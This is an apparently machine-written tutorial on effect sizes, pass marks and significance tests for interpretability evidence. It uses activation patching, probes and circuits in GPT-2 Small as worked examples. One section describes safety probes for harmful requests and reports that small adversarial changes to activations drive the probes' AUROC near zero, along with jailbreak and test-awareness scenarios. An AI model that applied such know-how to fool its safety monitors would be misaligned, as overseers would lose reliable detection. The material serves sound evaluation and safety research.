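# Effect size thresholds and uncertainty quantification in interpretability evidence

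## Measurements of a model's internals and the statistical terms

Interpretability research studies which parts of an AI model produce its answers and what information its internal numbers carry. The results are usually scores. A team might report that a handful of components reproduces 87% of a model's performance on some task, and readers must judge whether 87% is good. That judgement depends partly on how much the score would change if someone repeated the experiment with new inputs, and partly on how high a score the intended use requires. Statistics has terms for both, but this section first explains the scores, using one small task as an example.

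### The task and its circuit

GPT-2 Small is a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters. It is small by current standards, so its internals take little compute to study. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how the model does it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Researchers still use the task, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made it one of the four tasks in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods.

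Before picking a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called its logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. At zero, the two names are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the correct name by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Researchers like this measure partly because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit and so look like an improvement.

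A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from John, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

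To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues used *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution, crudely by setting its output to zero, or replaces it with a neutral value. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from its original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. By that measure, it had high *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the whole model's behaviour.

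Ablation can understate what a component does. When the same team removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

### Activation patching and recovery

*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs. The clean run uses the original sentence. The corrupted run uses a version with a key word changed, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now John. The patched run repeats the corrupted sentence, except that the chosen components take the values they had in the clean run. If the output swings back towards Mary, those components carry information that tells the two sentences apart. With invented logits, the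 runs might look like this:

| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| Patched | 15 | 13 | 2 |

*Normalised recovery* is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.80$$

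A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Values can fall outside this range, and the ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. For example, a clean difference of 1.0, a corrupted difference of 0.9 and a patched difference of 1.2 give a recovery of 3. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, clips every value to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging.

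Percentages that look alike can have different denominators. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's (3.10/3.56). Mueller and colleagues first subtract the score of a model with every component ablated from both values. If the ablated model had a logit difference of 1 (an invented figure), the same circuit would score 2.10/2.56, or 82%.

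Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit whose output needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does not recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys it. Restoring a component therefore tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

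A component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that what activation patching measures always includes interactions with other components. These interactions can be small in practice. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, changed a head upstream of a name mover in GPT-2 Small, and the name mover's effect shifted by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

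### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers its components pass along. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. A common form multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) trained such a probe on 300 sentences from the gift task to predict whether GPT-2 Small would get the name wrong, using 768 activations from one layer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case (here, a failure) scores higher than a random negative one (a success).

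A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model uses it takes an intervention, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. For example, in the gift task, GPT-2 Small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the gift was "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. A probe for failure that only recognised the word "keys" would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.84.

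*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or suppress a concept. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) follows the usual recipe. It takes the average activation over examples with the concept and subtracts the average over examples without it:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept. In the gift task, a natural candidate is the signal for the repeated name's position. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), this signal is the main thing that keeps the name movers from attending to the wrong name. The repeated name in the example sentence, John, comes second, so adding the direction that marks the first name as repeated should push the model from Mary towards John. The resulting change in logit difference would measure the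 effect of steering.

### From a sample of prompts to a general claim

All of these scores are averages or rates over some set of prompts. The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, including the inputs and interventions it averages over. The *estimate* is the number the study got from its sample. Leaving the estimand vague causes confusion even about something as simple as how well GPT-2 Small does the gift task. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, Mueller and colleagues 92%, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi 79.7%. These figures are compatible because each team generated its own sentences and they did not all define success the same way. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name outscored the wrong one, while the other two teams required the model to produce the right name.

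The estimand also includes how recovery is averaged across prompts. Suppose recovery is 0.80 on a prompt where the gap between clean and corrupted runs is 5, and 0.20 on a prompt where the gap is 1. The average of the two recoveries is 0.50, but dividing the total amount restored, 4.2, by the total gap, 6, gives 0.70.

Prompts also differ from one another, often by a lot. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on one prompt after another, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. The standard deviation, $s$, describes the spread among prompts. The *standard error* describes the uncertainty of their average, and for $n$ independently drawn prompts it is

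$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because the prompts still vary about as much as before.

A *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For large samples, a common version extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, but other methods can give different widths. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it leaves out errors from other sources, such as a metric that rewards damage to the wrong name.

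*Effect size* means how large a difference or association is, as opposed to how sure we are that it exists. Researchers can often report it in natural units, such as the 0.46 by which ablation lowered the logit difference. To compare effects measured on different scales, they use standardised versions such as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large (*Spark-LLM-Eval*, 2026). These labels don't depend on context, so a *d* of 0.8 could be harmless in one application and alarming in another.

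### Existence, size and importance

Whether an effect exists, how large it is, and whether it is large enough to matter are separate questions that are easily confused. A significance test addresses the first by starting from a null hypothesis, usually that the true effect is zero, and computing a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, and researchers then call the effect statistically significant. The estimate and its interval describe how large the effect is. Practical significance, or whether the effect is large enough to matter, depends on what someone intends to do with the result, so judging it requires a standard from outside the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the size and its uncertainty first and the p-value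 in support, since with enough data any non-zero difference becomes statistically significant.

An effect can thus be certain but trivial. *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026), a study of models that turn raw computer logs into structured records, compared error at three sequence lengths. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant, even after correction for multiple testing, but every effect size fell in the negligible range. Circuit comparisons could easily give the same result. If one circuit beat another by 0.01 in average recovery on 100,000 prompts, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, the standard error would be about 0.0008, so the difference would be clearly real but too small to matter for most purposes.

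With a small sample, a large estimated effect can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose a patch raises recovery by 0.30 on average over five prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error is 0.22, and a 95% interval suited to so few prompts runs from about −0.32 to 0.92, so the patch may raise recovery a lot or reduce it somewhat. The lack of significance does not show that the effect is negligible. Showing that requires a different kind of test.

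Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, to compare 24,576 features between failed and successful sentences. The strongest feature had a *d* of 2.93, with a p-value below one in ten billion after correction for the number of features. But when they generated the sentences from five random seeds, including the original, this feature ranked first only once. The ten strongest features in the original sample all had a *d* between 2.66 and 2.93, so small changes in the data can reorder them. Deleting the top feature also did not repair the failures, as correct answers on the "keys" sentences went from three in 45 to two. Failure rates on "keys" were stable, at between 75% and 93% for every seed, but the claim that this one feature lay behind the failures was not a stable finding.

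### The running example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a proposed circuit for the gift task in GPT-2 Small is faithful enough to rely on. She keeps the circuit fixed and draws 100 new prompts. For each prompt, she patches the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run and computes the recovery, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The average recovery is 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. Her *pass mark*, the fixed value that a metric must reach for a claim to be accepted, is 0.85. The estimand is the average recovery, under this patch, over all the prompts that her templates could generate.

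A standard deviation of 0.25 is large for a score that cannot exceed 1. Eighty prompts with a recovery of 0.995 and twenty with a recovery of 0.37 would produce the same mean and standard deviation, and the circuit would then account almost perfectly for most prompts and badly for a fifth of them. The "keys" sentences show that real data can contain groups that the circuit accounts for badly.

The sample average of 0.87 is 0.02 above the pass mark. Its standard error is 0.25/√100, or 0.025, which is larger than that margin, so the true average could be below the mark.

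## Fixed pass marks

The simplest way to decide whether the evaluator's circuit is faithful enough is to compare its score with the pass mark and stop there. If $\hat{r}$ is the average recovery in the sample and $c$ is the mark, the rule is:

$$\text{accept the claim if } \hat{r} \ge c$$

A circuit that scores 0.87 passes a threshold of 0.85, even if the score comes from only five prompts, because the rule doesn't include the standard error. Yet the standard error determines how often the rule wrongly passes or fails a circuit.

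### Error rates

Suppose a circuit's true average recovery is $\theta$ and the evaluator draws $n$ independent prompts. With enough prompts, the sample average follows a roughly normal distribution around $\theta$, so the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - c}{s/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between prompts and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Take a circuit with a true recovery of 0.80, which ought to fail. With 25 prompts the standard error is 0.05, so the circuit lies one standard error below the mark and passes about 16% of the time. With 100 prompts it lies two standard errors below and passes 2.3% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for other true values, keeping the standard deviation at 0.25.

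| True recovery | 25 prompts | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.83 | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.87 | 66% | 79% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A circuit whose true recovery is exactly at the 0.85 pass mark passes half the time at any sample size, because its estimate is as likely to land above the mark as below it. Classifying circuits close to the mark reliably takes a lot of data. With 100 prompts, one in five circuits at 0.83 still passes, and about a fifth of circuits at 0.87 fail.

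These rates are for a single circuit. If a team tries 20 circuits, each with a true recovery of 0.80 and each on its own 100 prompts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^{20} \approx 0.37$$

With 25 prompts each, it is 97%. The estimate for any circuit that passes this way must be at least 0.05 too high. Statistical corrections for trying many candidates exist, but the rule alone does not include them.

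Searches for circuits often test many candidates. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied how four models represent whether something is alive, tried circuits of increasing size and kept the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 85%. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used the same mark for protein sequence models and found that one of them needed about a quarter of its components to reach it. A search that stops at the first size to pass is more likely to pick a circuit whose faithfulness is overestimated by chance. The 37% figure doesn't apply directly here, because circuits of different sizes share components and are often tested on the same prompts. Testing the chosen circuit on new prompts, as the evaluator in the running example does, removes this selection bias.

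### How the choice of mark can change a result

Even with no sampling error, a different mark can lead to a different conclusion. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two versions of GPT-2 Small further from the same starting point. The standard version had ordinary training, while the robust version also practised on inputs that an algorithm had altered to mislead it. Both got the gift task right more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then counted how many of the model's 32,491 connections a circuit needed to reach various levels of faithfulness:

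| Faithfulness mark | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the standard model has the smaller circuit, at 85% the two tie, and at 95% the robust model's circuit is one-eighth the size of the standard model's. The ties may partly reflect the coarse grid of sizes that Elimadi tested. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the three other robust models that passed the study's checks, and in a pair trained on different text. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit, which would exclude the result at 70%. But a paper that reported only the 85% mark would have shown no difference between the models.

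### Areas under a curve

Mueller and colleagues faced a related problem when they designed MIB. Methods for finding circuits typically score each connection by its importance and keep those above some cut-off, which determines the circuit's size. If a benchmark compared methods at one size, the winner might depend on the size chosen. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculate two areas. With $f(C_k)$ as the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the connections, these are:

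$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It favours methods that find the components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and 0 is best. It favours methods that find every component with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. The benchmark approximates both areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

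CPR and CMD can rank methods differently because a circuit without the harmful components can outperform the full model, which gives it a faithfulness above 1. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 with no connections, 0.8 with 20% of them, 1.2 with 50% and 1 with all of them. Method B's circuits are the same except that their faithfulness is 1 at 50%. Then A has a CPR of 0.93 and a CMD of 0.23, while B has a CPR of 0.85 and a CMD of 0.15. A's higher CPR means it is better at finding the parts of the model that help performance, while B's lower CMD means its circuits reproduce the full model's behavior more closely.

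On the gift task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Circuits found by measuring the exact effect of each connection with activation patching had a CMD of 0.02, and several fast approximations reached 0.03. In Qwen-2.5, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, while the best approximation had 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Their main results table gives each score without an interval, so a reader can't tell from it whether 0.02 is really better than 0.03.

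Area scores don't depend on a single circuit size, but they give small circuits little weight. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the range, while those with more than 20% account for 80% of it, so a method gains little from finding excellent small circuits. When Elimadi calculated the area under the faithfulness curve, the standard model scored 0.87 and the robust model 0.60, even though the robust model needed far fewer connections to reach 90% or 95%. An area is useful for ranking methods, which is MIB's purpose, but an evaluator can't use it to judge whether her particular circuit is good enough. Mueller and colleagues also note that the best and worst possible values are hard to know in a realistic network.

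### A contract with eleven gates

Safety claims usually involve several pass marks at once. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew up eleven tests, called gates, for probes that predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful or a response unsafe. They applied the gates to models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) in five scenarios, such as jailbreaks and requests that mix languages. The first eight gates concern prediction, the ninth has no pass mark, and the last two concern causal claims.

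| Gate | Purpose | Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples represent the intended concept | At least 85% of positive examples unique, average length at least 5 tokens, categories balanced within 20 points | Partial: 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The probe reads from a suitable depth | 25% to 80% of the way through the model, with nearby layers reported | Pass |
| Shortcut | The probe doesn't depend on exact wording | AUROC falls by less than 0.15 after paraphrasing | Pass: fell by 0.007 |
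| Transfer | The probe works on new kinds of harm | AUROC of at least 0.75 on two unseen categories | Pass |
| Length control | The probe isn't just measuring length | AUROC within 0.05 when lengths match | Partial |
| Natural distribution | The probe works on real conversations | AUROC of at least 0.70 | Partial: passed on 4 benchmarks, 4 not run |
| Input only | Activations add to what the input words provide | AUROC at least 0.10 above a probe on the input embeddings | Pass, in most cases |
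| Permutation null | Training on shuffled labels finds nothing | AUROC of 0.45 to 0.55 | Pass |
| Obfuscation | Scores withstand altered activations | None | AUROC fell by 0.07 on average |
| Triangulation | Three intervention methods agree on the sizes of effects | Rank correlation of at least 0.6 for every pair | Fail in all four families |
| Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities intact | Loss under 2% on knowledge, maths and coding tests and under 0.5 on a ten-point chat scale, with refusals of safe requests up by less than 5 points | Llama passed, Qwen failed, others untested |

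Li and colleagues give a reason for each test, drawn either from earlier research on probes or from their own mistakes. For example, a bug once filled some training examples with placeholder text, and the probe reached a perfect AUROC by recognising the placeholders. They give much less justification for the thresholds, which they describe as operational choices. They say specifically that a correlation of 0.6 is not an established standard for claims about mechanisms.

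The triangulation gate compares three methods. Two of them add or swap values along a single direction in the activations, and their correlations with each other ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across the families. The third, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a patch from gradients, and it barely correlated with either of them. But triangulation also failed in a check on Llama and Gemma that used an intervention known to work, which had changed refusal rates by 71 and 46 percentage points. The failures may therefore be due to the test as much as to the probes, and Li and colleagues accept that the criterion needs calibrating.

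A probe can also pass a gate despite having the problem the gate was meant to catch. In the scenario that varied whether a request looked like part of a test, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The paraphrases kept these numbers, so the shortcut gate could not detect a probe that relied on them. Li and colleagues later ran a separate study with constant item numbers, new probes and no requests shared between training and test data. In that study, a probe that read only the prompt predicted unsafe responses from Llama with an AUROC of 0.983, and from the other three models with 0.889 to 0.938. These results are good evidence for the new probes but don't validate the old ones.

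#### Changes after the lock

Li and colleagues locked the contract on 17 April 2026, before the final runs, and recorded the version, which made later changes easy to identify. The main numerical marks stayed the same, but the team replaced two of the three methods in the triangulation test because the original methods' outputs were not comparable. They also strengthened the attack on the probes. A script written eleven days after the lock applied looser limits to the specificity tests, including 10% instead of 2% for maths. Llama passed under the original limits too, and no verdict changed from fail to pass.

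#### The comparator and the 0.03 band

The contract defines a probe's advantage as its AUROC minus that of a comparator that reads the text. In the test-awareness scenario, the first comparator was a list of 16 text patterns that signal a refusal. The probes' average advantage was 0.385, but the patterns did worse than chance on the instruction-tuned models. Li and colleagues then used safety judges, which are models that rate text for harm. Against the combined score of three judges, the probe's advantage was 0.08 for recognising harmful requests and −0.01 for predicting unsafe responses. Against the best single judge for each task, it was 0.018 and −0.010, respectively. The comparisons used different selections of probes, so the change of comparator may not explain the entire drop.

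Errors in a comparator can have an even larger effect. In one check, Li and colleagues accidentally reversed a judge's scores, which raised the advantage of the probe for Qwen from 0.030 to 0.818, enough to pass any reasonable mark.

Both +0.018 and −0.010 lie within the ±0.03 band that Li and colleagues use when describing results. They say that this does not establish that the probes and judges are equivalent. They had not justified 0.03 as the largest harmless difference, which depends on how someone will use the probe. They had also picked the best judge and the best type of probe after seeing the results, and had not calculated intervals that account for this selection. When they did calculate intervals, for 50 individual comparisons, the typical one extended 0.04 to either side of the estimate, even with 1,000 prompts, which is too wide to fit inside a ±0.03 band. In 23 of the 50 comparisons,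 the data were not enough to tell whether the probe was more than 0.03 worse.

#### Perturbed activations

Passing the gates for prediction also gives little indication of how a probe behaves when someone tries to fool it. Li and colleagues altered the activations in up to 20 small steps, each calculated to push the probe's score towards the wrong answer. The model's text stayed the same. In all ten cases they tested, the AUROC fell to 0.002 or less at the smallest attack size, so the probe ranked almost every positive example below almost every negative one. The average fall was 0.51. The same alterations reduced the AUROC of other probes at the same layer by more than 0.15 in all six cases that had such probes.

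Under a rule fixed in advance, a probe loses its claimed advantage if an attack lowers its AUROC by at least 0.15 while the comparator's changes by less than 0.05. All ten probes lost it, but the attack requires direct access to the activations, which an ordinary user doesn't have. In six of the ten cases, the AUROC on the attacked prompts was below 0.5 to begin with, so the attack did not destroy a working ranking.

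### Arguments for and against fixed marks

A fixed pass mark is simple, and anyone can check the verdict from the published number. If a team announces the mark before the analysis, it can't quietly relax the standard after a disappointing result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes this argument about interpretability research, where readers often can't tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. McCann set four marks for a complete explanation of a tiny model that processes brackets. The first required the explanation's predictions to diverge from the model's outputs by less than 0.0001 on average. The explanation missed this mark by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported the miss.

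The explanation was bound to meet the other three pass marks, so meeting them provided no evidence for it. McCann built the explanation from the model's own weights, so it automatically passed the test of matching those weights. The other two tests required a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects, but the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. McCann acknowledges all of this. The tests became informative only when applied to separately trained copies of the model, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

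The main objection to fixed pass marks is that they are often arbitrary. Round numbers such as 0.85, 0.6 and a proposed 0.8 for the overlap between circuits are easy to remember, but usually nothing important changes at exactly those points. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets out an evidence standard for claims about how models explain themselves, required a score of 2.0 on one control test. The results were 0.57 and 1.85, which both count as failures, though the second might have passed with a slightly different sample. The study deserves credit for keeping to its mark, but readers learn more from the scores than from the fact that both failed.

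A fixed pass mark also stays the same whatever the sample size. In the specificity gate, Qwen failed because its score on a maths test fell from 25 to 22 correct answers out of 100. Li and colleagues call this a genuine loss of capability. Yet even if those three questions were the only ones whose outcome changed, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. Llama passed the coding part of the gate after going from 79 to 78 correct answers out of 80, a loss of 1.3%. One more wrong answer would have made the loss 2.5%, over the 2% limit. With so few questions, the gate can't distinguish a loss of 2% from chance.

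Finally, a published mark gives researchers a target. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, warns that in research that relies on proxy tasks, the more people optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal behind it. A team that keeps adjusting its circuit until recovery reaches 0.85 may improve the score without understanding the model any better.

Researchers can use a fixed mark without reducing the result to pass or fail. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of models trained against faulty automatic checks, reports the margin and the full interval for every decision planned in advance, so no conclusion depends on "one number crossing one line". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which examines when language models decline to answer, fixed three bands instead of one mark. For one measure, an estimate of at least 0.50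 counted as a clear yes, an interval entirely below 0.20 as a clear no, and anything else as in between. The estimate was 0.062, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.095. The effect was statistically significant, but it counted as a clear no because the whole interval was below 0.20.

### The objection to summary statistics

All of these repairs assume that the metric is worth measuring, which Olah and Jermyn question in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that interpretability is a young field that still debates its most basic concepts, such as whether models have "features". Mature fields can rely on standard numbers because researchers know what those numbers mean and which few hypotheses they need to tell apart. In a young field, a single number hides most of the data and can easily mislead. Olah and Jermyn are particularly critical of papers that invent a metric, assume that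 it tracks some interesting property and then measure it carefully. Error bars make such work look rigorous, but they don't test whether the metric tracks the property.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to improve sparse autoencoders by changing the penalty that keeps most features inactive. The new version often did much better on the usual two metrics, preserving more of the model's performance for a given number of active features. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many were active far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs. A pass mark on either metric would have favoured the less interpretable version, and so would a confidence interval, because the improvement in the metrics was real.

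Olah and Jermyn don't reject quantitative evidence, and they admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. They judge a qualitative finding by whether its structure is too complex to be noise or an artefact of the method, as the structure of cells was under early microscopes. This test works for discovering something new and striking, but it is less helpful to an evaluator who already has a circuit and needs to know whether it accounts for enough of the model's behaviour.

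The reply to Olah and Jermyn is that someone who must approve or reject a system needs a stated criterion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how to build a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One of its patterns starts from the claim that the system meets a set of numerical thresholds. The developer must connect each threshold to a measurement, justify its value, and test how sensitive the conclusion is to the assumptions. A decision-maker without a stated threshold still applies a cut-off, but nobody can examine it or notice if it changes.

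This reply has become more pressing as interpretability has moved closer to practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that monitor a model's activations. A monitor needs a threshold to raise an alarm. But needing a threshold doesn't make the metric valid, so Olah and Jermyn's objection still applies to whatever number the developer chooses. The evaluator should therefore read the prompts on which her circuit recovers least, as well as check whether the average is above 0.85.

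## Statistical significance against a null comparison

A significance test compares a circuit's score with the scores expected if the claimed mechanism were absent, rather than with a threshold that someone chose. The evaluator's circuit for the gift task recovered 0.87 on average, but that would mean little if arbitrary sets of components in GPT-2 Small did just as well.

To find out, she could draw 99 random circuits of the same size as hers and measure their recovery on the same 100 prompts. The null hypothesis is that her circuit is no different from a random draw. If $B$ is the number of random circuits and $c$ is the number that score at least as high as hers, the p-value is

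$$p = \frac{1 + c}{B + 1}$$

The p-value is 0.01 if none of the 99 random circuits reaches 0.87, and 0.20 if 19 do. The formula counts the researcher's circuit as one of the draws, so with 99 random circuits the p-value can't fall below 0.01, however low they score.

### The choice of null

The same data can give very different p-values depending on the null hypothesis. The evaluator's average recovery has a standard error of 0.025, so it is about 35 standard errors above zero, and a test against zero recovery would give an extremely small p-value. But the average is only 0.8 standard errors above 0.85, so a one-sided test against a true recovery of 0.85 gives a p-value of 0.21, which is weak evidence that the circuit's true recovery exceeds 0.85.

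Interpretability researchers commonly use four nulls:

| Null | How to build it | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | Assume that the true average is zero, or chance level for a probe | The circuit or probe does something |
| Random circuit | Draw components at random, usually as many as the real circuit has | The choice of components matters |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and repeat the analysis | The method isn't just fitting noise |
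| Random weights | Apply the same method to an untrained copy of the model | Training produced the structure |

A circuit can have faithfulness above zero and still do no better than a random circuit. In *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, random circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam-style questions, so a circuit that scored 0.15 there would be no better than a random one. On other tasks, random circuits are much easier to beat. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, they trailed the discovered circuits by 86 to 94 percentage points at the size where the discovered circuits first reached 85% faithfulness. Almost any sensible method would beat them, so the comparison gives little indication of whether 85% is enough.

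Random circuits also need to match the discovered ones in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour led to different conclusions about its circuit. Across all circuit sizes, conclusions differed for 73% of pairs with discovered circuits and 68% with random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touched all 156 of the model's components, so they always led to the same conclusion. Among circuits of equal size, the rates were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

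*What Would Falsify It?* used two nulls to test a direction that was supposed to represent a cue about which answer to choose. Beating one null does not guarantee beating the other. The first was a direction fitted again after shuffling the answer options in the training data. If this new direction still changed the model's output, the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The second was a random direction drawn to match the way the model's activations normally vary. If it changed the output as much as the fitted direction did, the effect would not be specific to the fitted direction.

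### Tests of six published circuits

Formal hypothesis tests for circuits go back largely to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), which tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, made by using the Tracr compiler to turn short programs into model weights, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 Small, namely the gift-task circuit of Wang and colleagues and a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two are an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, in a tiny two-layer model, and a docstring circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code, in a tiny four-layer model.

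#### Equivalence, independence and minimality

Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit. The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model. For each input, Shi and colleagues recorded which of the two scored higher. If they are equivalent, each should win about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left|P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

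With $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, any win rate between 40% and 60% counts as equivalence. A circuit fails if the data reject the hypothesis that its win rate is in this range.

The *independence* test removes the circuit and examines the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remainder's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score. Shi and colleagues measured this relationship with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects non-linear dependence. They then shuffled the full model's scores across inputs many times to estimate how large the HSIC would be by chance. A circuit fails if its HSIC is unusually large compared with the shuffled values.

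The *minimality* test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. Removing any connection changes the output a little, so Shi and colleagues needed a baseline for negligible changes. They added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, removed one of its connections and recorded the change in output. They did this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis is that a connection in the original circuit matters more than at least 90% of these useless ones, and the test flags the connection as unnecessary if the data reject that hypothesis. Because the test checks many connections, they divided the significance level by the number of connections tested (the Bonferroni correction). A circuit fails if even one connection is flagged.

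| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail: beat the model on 3% of inputs | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail: 10% | Fail | Conflicting reports |
| Later year | Fail: 7% | Fail | Fail |
| Gift task | Fail: 24% | Fail | Fail |

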